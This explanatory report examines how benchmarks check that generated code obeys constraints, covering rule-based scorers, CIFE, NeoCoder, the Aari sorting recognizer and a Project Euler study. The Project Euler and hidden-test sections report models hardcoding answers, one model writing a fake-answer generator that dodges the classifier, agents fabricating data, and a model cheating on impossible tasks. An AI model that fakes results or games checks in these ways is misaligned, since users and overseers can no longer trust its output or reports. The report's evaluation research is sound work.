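An evaluator can also enforce a ban while the program runs, by refusing to load the forbidden module. *FindStatBench* (2026), which tests models on combinatorics problems, combines this with a syntax-tree search. In its four main runs, only two suspicious programs had valid syntax. Both imported the `sys` module, and the sandbox rejected them. Most of the other flags came from programs that were not valid Python, so a count of flags would have greatly overstated the cheating.

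Even a perfect ban on a library call can't show which algorithm the code uses instead. A `top_k` built on bubble sort and one built on merge sort both pass, which is fine here because the assignment allows either. But if a programmer asked for merge sort, bubble sort would still pass the unit tests and a ban on every library sort.

Requiring a call has a similar weakness, because a program can make the call and ignore the result:

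```python
from collections import Counter

def char_counts(text):
    Counter(text)
    return {c: text.count(c) for c in text}
```

This function calls `Counter`, discards the result, and then counts each character by scanning the whole text again. It returns the right counts and passes any check that looks only for the call. *SWE-IF* (2025) checks coding instructions with syntax trees, pattern matching and standard style-checking tools. It acknowledges that such checks occasionally err and says they cannot assess "algorithmic elegance".

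### How often a rule-based scorer was wrong

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) provides a rare count of a scorer's mistakes. The study mainly tested whether models obey constraints equally well when the prompt abbreviates them, for example by writing `[!Y]NO TW` to ban the styling tool Tailwind. Each of the 12 main tasks had six constraints, which a script checked by matching patterns in the code's imports and structure. Tang's *Constraint Satisfaction Rate* is the average share of the six that a program meets.

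Over 247 runs, the rate was 0.972 with abbreviated tags, 0.963 with short phrases and 0.970 with full sentences, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The tags made the constraints about 71% shorter. The content of a constraint mattered more than its format. Programs met 99.8% of ordinary constraints but only 90.5% of those Tang had chosen in advance because they ruled out a model's likely default approach.

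The scorer originally reported 73 failures in 1,482 checks. Tang found that 26 of them, more than a third, were false rejections caused by the scorer itself, leaving 47. Some rules had matched keywords in comments, some had failed to distinguish a variable from a module, and a list of permitted standard modules was incomplete. Another five failures came from a task with contradictory constraints, which required both a separate style file and a single-file answer.

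The audit provides much less evidence about false acceptances, because it covered only 30 randomly chosen passes, compared with all 67 failures that remained after an initial correction. Even if all 30 were right, the true error rate among passes could be nearly 10%. Among roughly 1,400 passes, that would be well over a hundred missed violations, more than the 47 confirmed ones. The paper attributes the audit to the author in one place and to four language models in another.

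One of Tang's follow-up tasks banned Python's `urllib` module and required raw sockets, a low-level way to communicate over a network. In all nine runs, the model used sockets but called `urllib.parse` to split the web address into parts, so the scorer failed all nine. This follows the wording of the ban, but if the aim was to make the model write the networking code itself, all nine programs did that. Tang acknowledges that banning the whole module may have been too broad. The ban in `top_k` is too narrow, because it names two functions and leaves equivalent ones available.

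Tang also concludes that models overestimate their own compliance, but the evidence is weak. One experiment showed a large gap, but Tang withdrew the data after discovering that a platform fault had produced 18 identical files. The remaining evidence comes from a later stage of the main experiment, in which a model audited the finished code. Its verdicts gave a compliance rate of 0.963, compared with 0.950 from the scorer. The model was too lenient in 29 disagreements with the scorer and too strict in 11.

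However, the 0.950 pass rate appears to predate the corrections, since 73 failures in 1,482 checks give a rate of 0.951, while 47 failures give 0.968. If the auditor model judged the same programs, it was slightly too strict on average, and many of its 29 "lenient" verdicts may have been correct. External checks are still sensible, but this comparison does not show that the model was less reliable than the script.

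### How CIFE writes and scores its constraints

CIFE's ban on "any built-in sorting functions" is broader than the one in `top_k`. It plausibly covers `heapq.nlargest`, and it clearly permits a hand-written helper named `sort`. The wording is closer to what a teacher would want, but a list of function names cannot fully capture it. Gunnu and colleagues instead give the code and its constraints to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which decides whether the code meets each constraint.

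GPT-4o-mini also helped write the constraints. The researchers took tasks from four existing collections, including real ChatGPT conversations and data-science exercises. For each task, the model picked the relevant categories from a list of 13, such as security or error handling. It then extracted the requirements already in the task, proposed five to ten more, and, with help from human annotators, filtered out any that were vague or irrelevant. Finally, the researchers merged the remaining constraints into the task description.

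The paper calls the resulting constraints "developer-specified", but in its worked example, a small web service for tracking products, four of the seven final constraints came from the model. These were reasonable, such as returning the answer in a standard data format, but no developer had asked for them. Human experts rated a sample of the constraints between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for being relevant, objective and limited to one requirement each.

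Two professional developers also checked a sample of the model's compliance verdicts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 between the model and the humans and 0.84 between the two humans. This is encouraging, but like the kappas in the Copilot study, the score pools different kinds of judgement, so the model could still be weak at spotting library sorts.

CIFE's Constraint Satisfaction Rate is much stricter than Tang's. A task counts only if the program meets *all* its constraints, so a program that meets six out of seven scores zero. CIFE's Soft Satisfaction Rate corresponds to Tang's measure and gives the same program 6/7, or 0.86. The C2A score is the share of programs that meet every constraint and are completely correct.

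The researchers tested 14 models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. These five cover the range:

| Model | Average share of constraints met | All constraints met | All met and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79.4% | 35.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |

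Much of the gap between the first two columns of figures, which Gunnu and colleagues emphasise, arises because the strict rate counts only code that meets every constraint. If GPT-4o met each of seven constraints independently 92.4% of the time, it would meet all seven only 58% of the time. Its actual rate, 65.6%, is a little higher. The strict rate is the right one for a programmer who needs every requirement met, but it is a poor measure of how well a model obeys any particular rule.

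The paper also doesn't report how often models obeyed the ban on built-in sorting. It gives results by category, and the sorting ban belongs to "Code Structure and Modularity", which also covers quite different requirements. Security and optimisation were the hardest categories.

### Correct programs that break the rules

CIFE does not measure how often code passes its tests while breaking a constraint, because the researchers ran no unit tests. GPT-4o-mini judged correctness too, and the paper gives no separate rate for correctness. The table shows only the opposite case, in which code meets every constraint but is not completely correct. This was true of nearly 18% of GPT-4o's programs.

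Each problem in *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has one executable test for correctness and another for whether the code follows the instructions, which cover matters such as style, variable names and specific algorithms. On the English versions of 810 problems in eight programming languages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code was correct 38.5% of the time and followed the instructions 22.6% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 36.8% and 23.0%. The scores are low partly because the annotators removed questions that half of a group of models could answer.

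The paper does not report how often the two tests disagreed, but these figures set a minimum. Even if every Claude program that followed the instructions was also correct, 15.9% of all its programs were correct but broke an instruction, which is at least 41% of the correct ones. The true share could be much higher. It covers all kinds of instructions, so it is not an error rate for call bans.

An earlier study, *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), provides the missing figure for banned techniques. The researchers asked GPT-4 to solve 199 of the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces, then to list the techniques in each solution. To push models away from their usual solutions, they banned one of the listed techniques at random and asked again. They repeated this up to five times per problem to create NeoCoder, a dataset of problems with increasingly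 long lists of bans. The list for one problem included for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples.

They then tested models on these problems, running the tests and asking GPT-4 which techniques each program used. The results for GPT-4's own programs were:

| Techniques banned | Problems | Passed the tests | Passed and obeyed every ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 11.6% | 8.1% |
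| 2 | 198 | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 194 | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 176 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 97 | 2.1% | 0% |

With one ban, about 30% of the programs that passed the unit tests used the forbidden technique. The share rose to about half with two bans and about 70% with three. The samples are small, with only about 23 passing programs in the first row and two in the last. Among all programs, including those that failed the tests, the share that obeyed every ban fell from 75.4% with one ban to 14.4% with five.

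These figures depend on how well GPT-4 detected techniques. It chose from a fixed list of 34, which mixes pieces of syntax, such as "for loop", with broader ideas, such as "greedy algorithm" and "sorting". A syntax tree would identify the loops more reliably. A language model has an advantage over a list of function names in detecting sorting, since it can recognise a hand-written sort as well as a library call. Some labels also overlap. "Dictionary" and "hashmap" usually mean the same thing in Python, so a program that uses a dictionary might pass or fail a ban on hashmaps depending on which label GPT-4 picks.

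In a pilot, GPT-4 found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer found. Lu and colleagues do not report how often it listed a technique that the program did not use. Such false detections matter more as bans accumulate. If GPT-4 wrongly detected each banned technique 5% of the time, and these errors were independent, it would reject 23% of compliant programs under five bans. Some of the fall in compliance could therefore come from these errors. *CreativityPrism* (2025) later reused the dataset and kept the same detection model, so the same uncertainty applies to its scores.

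## Project Euler: code that returns an answer without computing it

`char_counts` passes a check for `Counter` because the check ignores where the returned counts come from. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath traced the returned value to its source in thousands of Java methods that language models had written. A method could use any algorithm, as long as it computed its answer instead of returning a memorized or made-up number.

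The problems came from Project Euler, a website that has published mathematical puzzles for programmers since 2001. Each puzzle has a single numerical answer. Problem 1, for example, is to find the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1000, which is 233168. Having a single answer makes scoring easy, but it also means a program can pass by returning that number without computing it.

### What the models had to write

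Adikari and Herath took the first 1,000 Project Euler problems and withheld eight to see how models would handle missing files. They gave the other 992 to three low-cost models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All three ran in Cursor, and Haiku also ran in Claude Code; these coding tools read the problem files and wrote the Java. Each of the four combinations of model and tool ran once with the *batch prompt*, which asked for one file of methods per hundred problems, and once with the *separate-file prompt*, which asked for one file per problem. The eight runs produced only 7,593 methods because some skipped whole blocks of problems.

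Both prompts told the model not to insert known answers directly and not to validate its code. They also included a template that passes the output of the generated logic to `setAnswer`, which stores the answer in the response. Inserting an invented number arguably doesn't violate the ban on known answers, but it clearly departs from the template.

Another line, worded less carefully, told the model to "just put the first output you generate inside the method". The researchers meant the first draft of the code, but a model could read this as permission to insert an answer.

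Every one of the 7,593 methods had the required signature, and 38.4% of them did not compute the value they returned.

### Following the answer back to its source

The researchers' classifier uses static analysis. It finds the expression passed to `setAnswer`, follows any constants back to where the code defines them, and removes layers that merely pass a value along. This invented solution to problem 1 shows why those steps matter:

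```java
public ResponseDto Question1() {
    ResponseDto responseDto = new ResponseDto();
    long sum = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i < 1000; i++)
        if (i % 3 == 0 || i % 5 == 0) sum += i;
    long known = 233168;
    long result = known;
    responseDto.setAnswer(String.valueOf(result));
    return responseDto;
}
```

The code calls `setAnswer` with `String.valueOf(result)`, which is `result` converted to text. `result` is a copy of `known`, which is a *literal*, a value typed directly into the code. The loop computes the right sum, but the returned value doesn't depend on it. A check that only looked for a loop would accept this method.

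The classifier assigns each method to one of six classes:

| Class | Example for problem 1 | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine computation | The loop above, then `setAnswer(sum)` | 4,434 |
| Literal despite real code | The loop above, then `setAnswer(233168)` | 246 |
| Hardcoded constant | `setAnswer(233168)` alone | 1,280 |
| Acknowledged placeholder | `setAnswer(42)`, with a comment calling it a placeholder | 317 |
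| Prose in place of a value | `setAnswer("Logic to add the multiples")` | 100 |
| Answer never set | `return responseDto`, with no call to `setAnswer` | 1,216 |

Code counts as "genuine computation" if it attempts to work out the answer, even with a wrong formula. The 38.4% figure excludes the 246 methods that computed a result with real code but returned a literal instead. Including them raises the figure to 41.6%.

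### One correct answer in seven

Adikari and Herath then called every method once, with a 60-second limit. Of 7,936 requests, 6,981 returned an answer, and 900 of those answers (12.9%) were correct. Methods in the genuine class returned 3,991 answers, of which 771 (19.3%) were correct. All other methods returned 2,990 answers, of which 129 (4.3%) were correct.

Of the 900 correct answers, 129 (14.3%) came from code that the classifier did not accept as genuine computation. The Copilot study lacks this kind of figure for the share of working programs that failed the check on their method. An evaluator who looked only at answers would have accepted all 129.

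These failures differ in kind. The researchers compared 1,843 returned literals with the published answers and found 92 matches. Some of the 92 may have come from methods that also contained real computation, like the example above. The paper does not count these separately, but the class counts for each run imply that at least 31 matches came from methods with no computation.

The remaining 37 correct answers are harder to explain. Of these, 36 came from GPT-5.4 mini's run with the separate-file prompt and, by elimination, belong to the class "answer never set". That label cannot be accurate, because every request in that run returned an answer.

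The paper mentions wrappers that forward the request to another class, and these 37 cases could be such wrappers. The other class may well compute the answer properly, in which case the classifier was wrong to reject the code. Excluding these cases, 92 of 900 correct answers, about one in ten, bypassed computation.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a checker that traces numbers in AI-written research papers to the experiments that supposedly produced them. Human readers agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But they could also trace most of the numbers in their samples that it failed to certify, so the researchers send those numbers to a person instead of counting them as false. Adikari and Herath could have sent their "answer never set" cases to a person too.

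Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that a check that looks for a number anywhere in the AI's files would accept 87–95% of the numbers taken from the wrong experiment. A check that looks for a loop anywhere in a Java method has the same flaw.

Pooling the runs by model gives these results:

| Model | Methods with no attempt to compute | Genuine-class answers that were correct | Correct answers | Correct answers from other classes |
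|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 44.0% | 395 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 27.9% | 264 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | 9.2% | 241 | 11 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.4 mini's correct answers were not classed as genuine, though more than half of these were the 36 unexplained cases. Haiku attempted the computation far more often than the other models and was usually wrong.

Adikari and Herath conclude that Haiku, which followed the instruction most often, was the least likely to compute correctly, and that the model that ignored the instruction most often was the most accurate. The pooled figures support only the conclusion about Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini skipped the computation most often, but Gemini was more accurate when it attempted the computation.

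Across the eight runs, the paper reports a correlation of −0.91 between attempting the computation and getting it right. The correlation weakens to −0.78 without GPT-5.4 mini's batch run, which attempted only 128 problems, all among the first 200, and got 90.6% of them right. The paper notes that the runs attempted different problems and that the correlation doesn't show that obedience harms accuracy. A model that skips hard problems will look more accurate on the rest.

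Among the first hundred problems, 44.3% of the literals matched the published answer, compared with 0.1% from problem 401 onward. People have discussed the early problems online for years, so the models had probably seen those answers in training. For later problems, the literals were mostly made up. Comparing the output with the published answer catches nearly all the made-up numbers, but it cannot catch a correct answer that the model memorized.

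### A generator of false answers

In its batch run, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a routine that produces a different number for each problem. In condensed form, it looks like this:

```java
long fakeAnswer(int n) {
    long v = 97L * n + 13;
    for (int i = 0; i < 5 + n % 7; i++) {
        v = 31 * v + n % (i + 3);
        v ^= v << 7;
        v ^= v >>> 9;
    }
    return Math.abs(v);
}
```

The routine scrambles the problem's number and returns the result, using nothing else about the problem. The run contained 792 such methods, exactly the number of problems the model received after problem 200. The model seems to have stopped solving problems at that point and filled in the rest with this routine. All 792 methods returned wrong answers.

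Searching for literals cannot find these answers because the code calculates them, and searching for repeated answers fails because each one is different. The classifier labelled the same number of methods, 792, "answer never set" in this run, but that label is also wrong, since all of them returned a value. Each method probably called a helper that filled in the response, and the classifier did not follow the call.

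The classifier was therefore right, but for the wrong reason. If the model had written `responseDto.setAnswer(fakeAnswer(347))` inside the method for problem 347, the classifier would have found a computed value and no literal answer, and would probably have accepted the method as genuine.

Something like this may have happened in GPT-5.4 mini's run with the separate-file prompt. The classifier labelled 577 of the run's methods genuine, and at least 377 of those must have been for problems after number 200. The run got none of those later problems right, yet all 577 methods returned an answer without crashing or running out of time. By contrast, in Haiku's Cursor run with the same prompt, only 575 of the 832 methods labelled genuine returned an answer.

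Wrong formulas that run quickly could also explain GPT-5.4 mini's results, and the running times would help show whether they do. If many of the 577 are fabricated, the classifier's false acceptances are a bigger problem than its false rejections, and 38.4% is too low.

Adikari and Herath write that only two signals expose the generator: it runs about a thousand times faster than a genuine attempt, and it is never right. A simpler clue is that hundreds of methods for unrelated problems share one routine and pass it only the problem's number. A reader, or a tool that compares the methods' code instead of their answers, would detect this quickly.

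Coding agents have fabricated results in scientific work too. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce results from 30 physics papers, and found agents fabricating data to produce files in the required format. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes earth science agents that, when a download failed, filled variables with random numbers and named the variables as if they held output from a climate or weather model. The agents' developers added a static check that stops the program when it finds this pattern, and the check has since caught real cases. But a rule against random-number generators would miss GPT-5.4 mini's routine, which uses ordinary arithmetic and returns the same number every time.

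### Hidden tests

Hidden tests, which run a program on inputs that the model has not seen, can't catch a hardcoded answer in `Question1()` because the method takes no input. Evaluators often use such tests for this purpose. If the method took the upper limit as a parameter, an evaluator could also test it with a limit of 2,000, and code that always returns 233168 would fail.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried hidden tests on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. It let coding agents read and edit most of the tests but held back up to ten per problem. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never.

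The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition, but for one input its test accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1. Codex hardcoded answers to four of the nine, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. An agent could hardly pass some of these tests without hardcoding.

The hidden tests flagged some legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. They also passed three of Claude Code's programs that used a shortcut, which worked only because the tests for that problem were poorly chosen. Gabor and colleagues found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. They mainly reviewed programs that at least one automatic method had flagged, so they could have missed hardcoding that none of the methods detected.

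### Single runs, small models and one unusual prompt

Adikari and Herath ran each combination of model, tool and prompt only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between runs. Those differences were large even for the same model. With the batch prompt, Haiku skipped the computation 10.7 percentage points more often in Cursor than in Claude Code on the problems both runs covered. With the separate-file prompt, it skipped the computation 13.5 points less often in Cursor. The 38.4% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a general rate for these models, let alone for AI-written code.

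The paper also contradicts itself in several places. Its abstract mentions eight classes, though the classifier has six. The lowest coverage of the problems is 89.9% in the text but 80.1% in the table. The figure of 38.4% appears as 37.8% in the conclusion, and one passage attributes 864 methods to the generator instead of 792. The counts in the tables add up, so they are safer to use.

The low scores are weak evidence of what stronger models can do. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed attempts at problems 943 to 992 and estimated that GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had an even chance of solving problems that took the fastest human solvers about 4.3 hours. Adikari and Herath's eight runs produced only two correct answers to problems 901 to 1000.

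Project Euler later removed its tables of fastest solvers, explaining that cheats and people using generative AI had polluted them. The human times may therefore be too short, which would make the estimate of 4.3 hours too low.

The models' behaviour probably depended on the setting as well as on their ability. Adikari and Herath asked for solutions in bulk, forbade any checking, and gave the models no way to report that a problem was too hard. They suggest that letting a model admit failure might change its behaviour considerably.

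Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes a test using coding tasks that were impossible by design, so the only honest response was to give up. With minimal instructions, Haiku 4.5 cheated on 30% of the tasks. When the prompt banned hardcoding and asked the model to report any task it found infeasible, it still cheated on 23%. The same prompt cut the older Claude Haiku 3.5's rate from 33% to 5%.

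## Students' sorting programs: recognising an algorithm from the structure of the code

Banning library calls does not show whether a program uses merge sort or bubble sort. To find that out, a checker has to look for features that distinguish the algorithms. Aari, a tool from what is now Aalto University in Finland, does this for Java programs that sort a list of numbers, labelling each one as bubble sort, insertion sort, selection sort, merge sort or quicksort. The project began with a master's thesis, Taherkhani's *Static Program Analysis for Recognizing Sorting Algorithms* (2008), and continued until 2013.

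Aari's developers wanted to help teachers mark programming exercises. Taherkhani, Korhonen and Malmi (2012), in *Classifying and Recognizing Students' Sorting Algorithm Implementations*, point out that teachers cannot make students use a particular algorithm by testing a program's output. People wrote all the programs in these studies, years before code assistants appeared, but Aari uses static analysis, so the same method works on code from a language model.

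### Loops, recursion and the roles of variables

Aari first converts each program into a list of features. Some are counts, such as the number of lines, loops, variables and assignments. Others are yes-or-no, such as whether the function calls itself, whether it uses an auxiliary array, and whether the outer of two nested loops counts up while the inner one counts down.

The most unusual features are *roles of variables*, which describe how a program uses each variable. Jorma Sajaniemi introduced them in 2002 to help beginners learn programming, and found that nine roles covered 99% of the variables in 109 beginners' programs. The list has since grown to eleven. This selection sort contains several of them:

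```java
static void selectionSort(int[] a) {
    for (int i = 0; i < a.length - 1; i++) {
        int min = i;
        for (int j = i + 1; j < a.length; j++)
            if (a[j] < a[min]) min = j;
        int t = a[i];
        a[i] = a[min];
        a[min] = t;
    }
}
```

The loop counters `i` and `j` are *steppers*, which move through a series of values. `t` is a *temporary*, which holds a value briefly during the swap. `min` is a *most-wanted holder*, which keeps the best item found so far, here the position of the smallest.

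Aari detects roles with Bishop and Johnson's tool, which collects every use of a variable and applies a set of rules. One rule checks whether the program assigns the variable inside a branch whose condition uses that variable, as it does with `min`. Renaming `min` would not change its role.

### A decision tree with four tests

Taherkhani's *Using Decision Tree Classifiers in Source Code Analysis to Recognize Algorithms* (2011) used a standard method called C4.5 to choose which features to test. The training data were 209 sorting programs, mostly from textbooks and websites, each labelled with its algorithm.

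C4.5 favours tests that leave the least uncertainty about the label. It measures uncertainty as *entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of programs with label i. The 209 programs included 52 insertion sorts, 43 selection sorts, 41 bubble sorts, 39 quicksorts and 34 merge sorts, which gives an entropy of 2.31 bits. Separating the 73 recursive programs (the merge sorts and quicksorts) from the rest reduces the average entropy to 1.37 bits. C4.5 also divides this reduction by the entropy of the split, to avoid favouring tests with many outcomes.

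The resulting tree uses only four features:

```
Does the function call itself?
  Yes: Is a recursive call its last step?
         Yes: quicksort
         No:  merge sort
  No:  Does it have a most-wanted holder?
         Yes: selection sort
         No:  Does the inner loop's counter start from the outer loop's?
                Yes: insertion sort
                No:  bubble sort
```

Two tests are enough to label the selection sort above correctly: it does not call itself, and it has a most-wanted holder, a variable that keeps the best value found so far. A Java version of the merge sort at the start of this report also needs two tests. It calls itself, and it merges the halves after the recursive calls. Quicksort also calls itself, but it divides the list first and makes the recursive calls last.

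The tree never checks whether a "merge sort" merges anything. This function would get the same label:

```java
static void mergeSort(int[] a, int lo, int hi) {
    if (hi - lo < 2) return;
    int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
    mergeSort(a, lo, mid);
    mergeSort(a, mid, hi);
    Arrays.sort(a, lo, hi);
}
```

The program sorts correctly, but Java's library does all the sorting. The four tests are good at telling five known algorithms apart, which is easier than checking whether a program uses one of them.

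Taherkhani estimated the tree's accuracy by *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which builds a tree from all the programs but one, tests it on the remaining program, and repeats this for every program. The trees labelled 205 of the 209 programs correctly, or 98.1%. The four errors were all insertion sorts labelled as bubble sorts.

### Results on students' programs

Taherkhani and colleagues then tested the tree on programs from a first-year course. In the first week, before any lectures on sorting, students had to write a method that sorts an array of integers. After the lectures, they had to implement an algorithm from the course material. The researchers first ran output tests and kept the programs that passed, 112 from the first round and 80 from the second. Only one program failed in each round.

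Students could choose their algorithm, so the study measures how well Aari recognises algorithms, not how often students disobeyed a request. The researchers also classified every program by hand and compared their labels with Aari's:

| Type of program | Programs | Counted as correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 29 | 28 |
| Insertion sort | 17 | 16 |
| Selection sort | 36 | 36 |
| Merge sort | 20 | 12 |
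| Quicksort | 34 | 34 |
| Insertion sort that swaps | 10 | 10 |
| Selection sort that swaps in the inner loop | 13 | 3 |
| Anything else | 33 | 5 |
| **Total** | **192** | **144** |

The reported accuracy of about 90% on the five known sorts is the average of the five separate rates. Across all the programs, accuracy was 71% in the first round and 81% in the second. It was higher in the second round because students had by then learned the standard algorithms. Quicksort and merge sort made up 60% of the second-round programs, compared with 5% in the first round.

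Aari recognised merge sort less reliably than the other four algorithms. The students' merge sorts all followed the usual recursive pattern, but Aari failed to detect the recursion in four of them and labelled them bubble sort. In four others, it misidentified a recursive call as the last step and labelled them quicksort. These errors came from the code that extracts the features, so a better decision tree would not have prevented them.

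Aari's error rates depend heavily on which algorithm the teacher requests. A teacher who accepted only the programs Aari labelled merge sort would have rejected eight of the 20 real merge sorts but accepted no other programs. For bubble sort, the teacher would have rejected only one of the 29 real ones but accepted 19 other programs, 40% of all those accepted. A class told to write bubble sort would submit a different mix of programs, but Aari would still tend to mislabel other programs as bubble sort.

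### The cost of having no "none of these" label

Bubble sort has so many false acceptances because it is the tree's default label. The tree assigns it to any program, even an empty function, that has no recursion, no most-wanted holder and no inner loop that starts from the outer loop's counter.

Four students called Java's library sort. Their programs contain no loops or recursion of their own, so Aari labelled all four as bubble sort. If the teacher had asked for bubble sort, Aari would have accepted them. A simple search for the library call, like the one for `sorted` in the `top_k` assignment, would have caught them.

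The other 29 programs in the last category included four heapsorts, one Shellsort, a hybrid of quicksort and selection sort, and 16 methods that students had invented. Five more were variants of gnome sort, which moves back and forth through the list swapping neighbours. Two programs sorted by chance, and both passed the output tests. One was a variant of bogosort, which shuffles the whole list until it is in order, and the other swapped random pairs.

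Every program in this category had to receive one of the five labels. The researchers nevertheless counted five of the programs as correct because they were selection sorts or quicksorts that used an extra array. That seems fair, but putting these programs in a separate category was odd, since the researchers also write that a quicksort with extra arrays still counts as quicksort.

Of Aari's 48 errors, 28 were in this category. If Aari had been able to answer "none of these" and had done so perfectly, its overall accuracy could have risen from 75% to about 90%. The researchers instead suggest training the tool on more algorithms. That would help with heapsort, but an invented method has no established label for the tool to learn.

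Taherkhani's doctoral dissertation, *Automatic Algorithm Recognition Based on Programming Schemas and Beacons* (2013), tested a larger decision tree that added ten algorithms for searching, traversing trees, maintaining heaps and finding shortest paths. Its accuracy was 97.4% in cross-validation on 431 programs, but 77% on the 192 student programs, barely better than the original tree. None of the new labels was a complete sorting algorithm, so there was still no correct label for the heapsorts.

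### Insertion sort with swaps

Labelling the programs by hand required decisions about what counts as each algorithm. The most important decision concerned insertion sort, which usually saves the new element, shifts larger ones to the right, and puts the saved element in the gap. Ten students instead swapped the new element with its left neighbour until it reached the correct position. The researchers excluded these programs from "pure" insertion sort and called them inefficient variations.

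Their reason was that the swaps are unnecessary and often reflect a misunderstanding. To insert 1 in front of 2, 3 and 4, the shifting version takes five assignments (one to save the 1, three shifts and one to put it back). Swapping takes nine, three for each of the three swaps. But the two versions can make the same comparisons, and they produce the same list after each insertion. Swapping takes less than three times as many assignments as shifting, and both versions take O(n²) time on a shuffled list.

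The researchers acknowledge that some textbooks print a version of insertion sort that uses swaps. They give bubble sort its own category, despite its inefficiency, because textbooks cover it widely. By that standard, insertion sort with swaps should count as insertion sort. A student who copied it from one of those textbooks could reasonably object to failing.

However, separating the two versions makes sense if the goal is to give feedback, which was one of the researchers' aims. A teacher can accept the program as insertion sort and still point out the unnecessary swaps. Similarly, when the researchers scored Aari, they counted its answer as correct if it labelled the swapping version insertion sort.

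Swapping also brings insertion sort very close to bubble sort. Both of these fragments sort an array `a` of length `n`, using a helper that exchanges two elements:

```java
// Insertion sort with swaps
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    for (int j = i; j > 0; j--)
        if (a[j] < a[j - 1]) swap(a, j, j - 1);

// Bubble sort
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    for (int j = n - 1; j > i; j--)
        if (a[j] < a[j - 1]) swap(a, j, j - 1);
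```

The two programs differ only in where the inner loop starts and stops. The first extends a sorted section at the front one element at a time, while the second brings the smallest remaining element forward. The tree's last test separates them correctly because only the first starts `j` at `i`. A checker that measured overall resemblance would probably treat them as the same algorithm.

### Selection sort without a most-wanted holder

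Thirteen students wrote a different borderline program:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++)
    for (int j = i + 1; j < n; j++)
        if (a[j] < a[i]) swap(a, i, j);
```

Each pass puts the smallest remaining element at position `i`, as selection sort does. But the program swaps whenever it finds a smaller element, instead of storing the position of the smallest and swapping once. The researchers treated it as a variation of selection sort, but conceded that someone could legitimately disagree because it never stores that position. Some websites call it exchange sort, and others call it bubble sort. The objection to calling it bubble sort is stronger, because the program compares elements that are not neighbours.

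Aari labelled ten of the 13 programs as insertion sort. These programs keep the smallest element so far in `a[i]`, so they need no separate variable for it, and the inner loop starts from the outer loop's counter.

The three programs that Aari labelled selection sort did store the position of the smallest element, but never used it. The researchers ignored unused variables when they classified programs by hand, but Aari counted them, so its label was correct because of a variable that had no effect. Adding a similar unused variable to a bubble sort could presumably make Aari label it selection sort.

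These ten errors also make one published figure misleading. Taherkhani and colleagues report that 80% of the programs labelled insertion sort were correct, based on 16 correct labels and four wrong ones. That count cannot include all ten of these programs. If they are all included, and insertion sorts with swaps are counted as correct, the figure is at most 70%.

A third boundary was less principled. One student built a sorted list by inserting each number in its place in a second array. The researchers admitted that this works much like insertion sort, but classified it as an invented method because it used three loops. That is a weak reason to call it a different algorithm, since another student could move one of the loops into a helper function without changing what the program does.

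One researcher made the first classification, a second reviewed it, and all three then discussed the difficult programs until they agreed. The Copilot researchers settled their selection-sort dispute in a similar way. This is a sensible way to decide, but it does not show how often the researchers would have disagreed working independently.

### Schemas and beacons

In *Automatic Algorithm Recognition Based on Programming Schemas* (2011), Taherkhani tried a method that can reject a program. The method searches the code for a *schema*, an outline of an algorithm that omits details such as the type of loop. The selection sort schema is an outer loop that contains an inner loop followed by a swap. The merge sort schema divides the list, makes two recursive calls and then uses more loops to merge. The fake `mergeSort` above has no merging loops, so it should not match.

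Bubble sort and the two swapping variations share a schema, two nested loops with a swap in the inner one. The method tells them apart by *beacons*, smaller clues such as whether the program compares neighbouring elements. Psychologists who study programming had used both terms to describe how experts understand code.

The method recognised 325 of 368 sorting programs, or 88.3%. Merge sort was again the hardest to recognise, because people write the merging step in many ways. The method missed one of the 34 examples from textbooks and other sources, but it missed 12 of the 20 that students wrote. On the students' examples, it did worse than the original tree.

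It did much better on other algorithms. It wrongly matched ten (9%) of the 111 programs outside its target group. Four of the ten combined quicksort with a simpler sort, and it labelled them quicksort, which many programmers would accept. Among the 33 unusual student programs, it wrongly matched only one, and it correctly rejected all four library calls.

However, Taherkhani had designed the schemas by studying the same programs, so the results don't show how well the method would work on new ones.

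*Beacon- and Schema-Based Method for Recognizing Algorithms from Students' Source Code* (Taherkhani and Malmi, 2013) combines schemas with a decision tree. The program first finds the part of the code that matches a schema, then computes the features from that part alone. This prevents unrelated code, such as a loop that prints the results, from affecting the label. The new tree also has separate labels for both swapping variations, for bubble sort that stops early, and for quicksort with a better choice of pivot. A teacher could use these labels to give more specific feedback.

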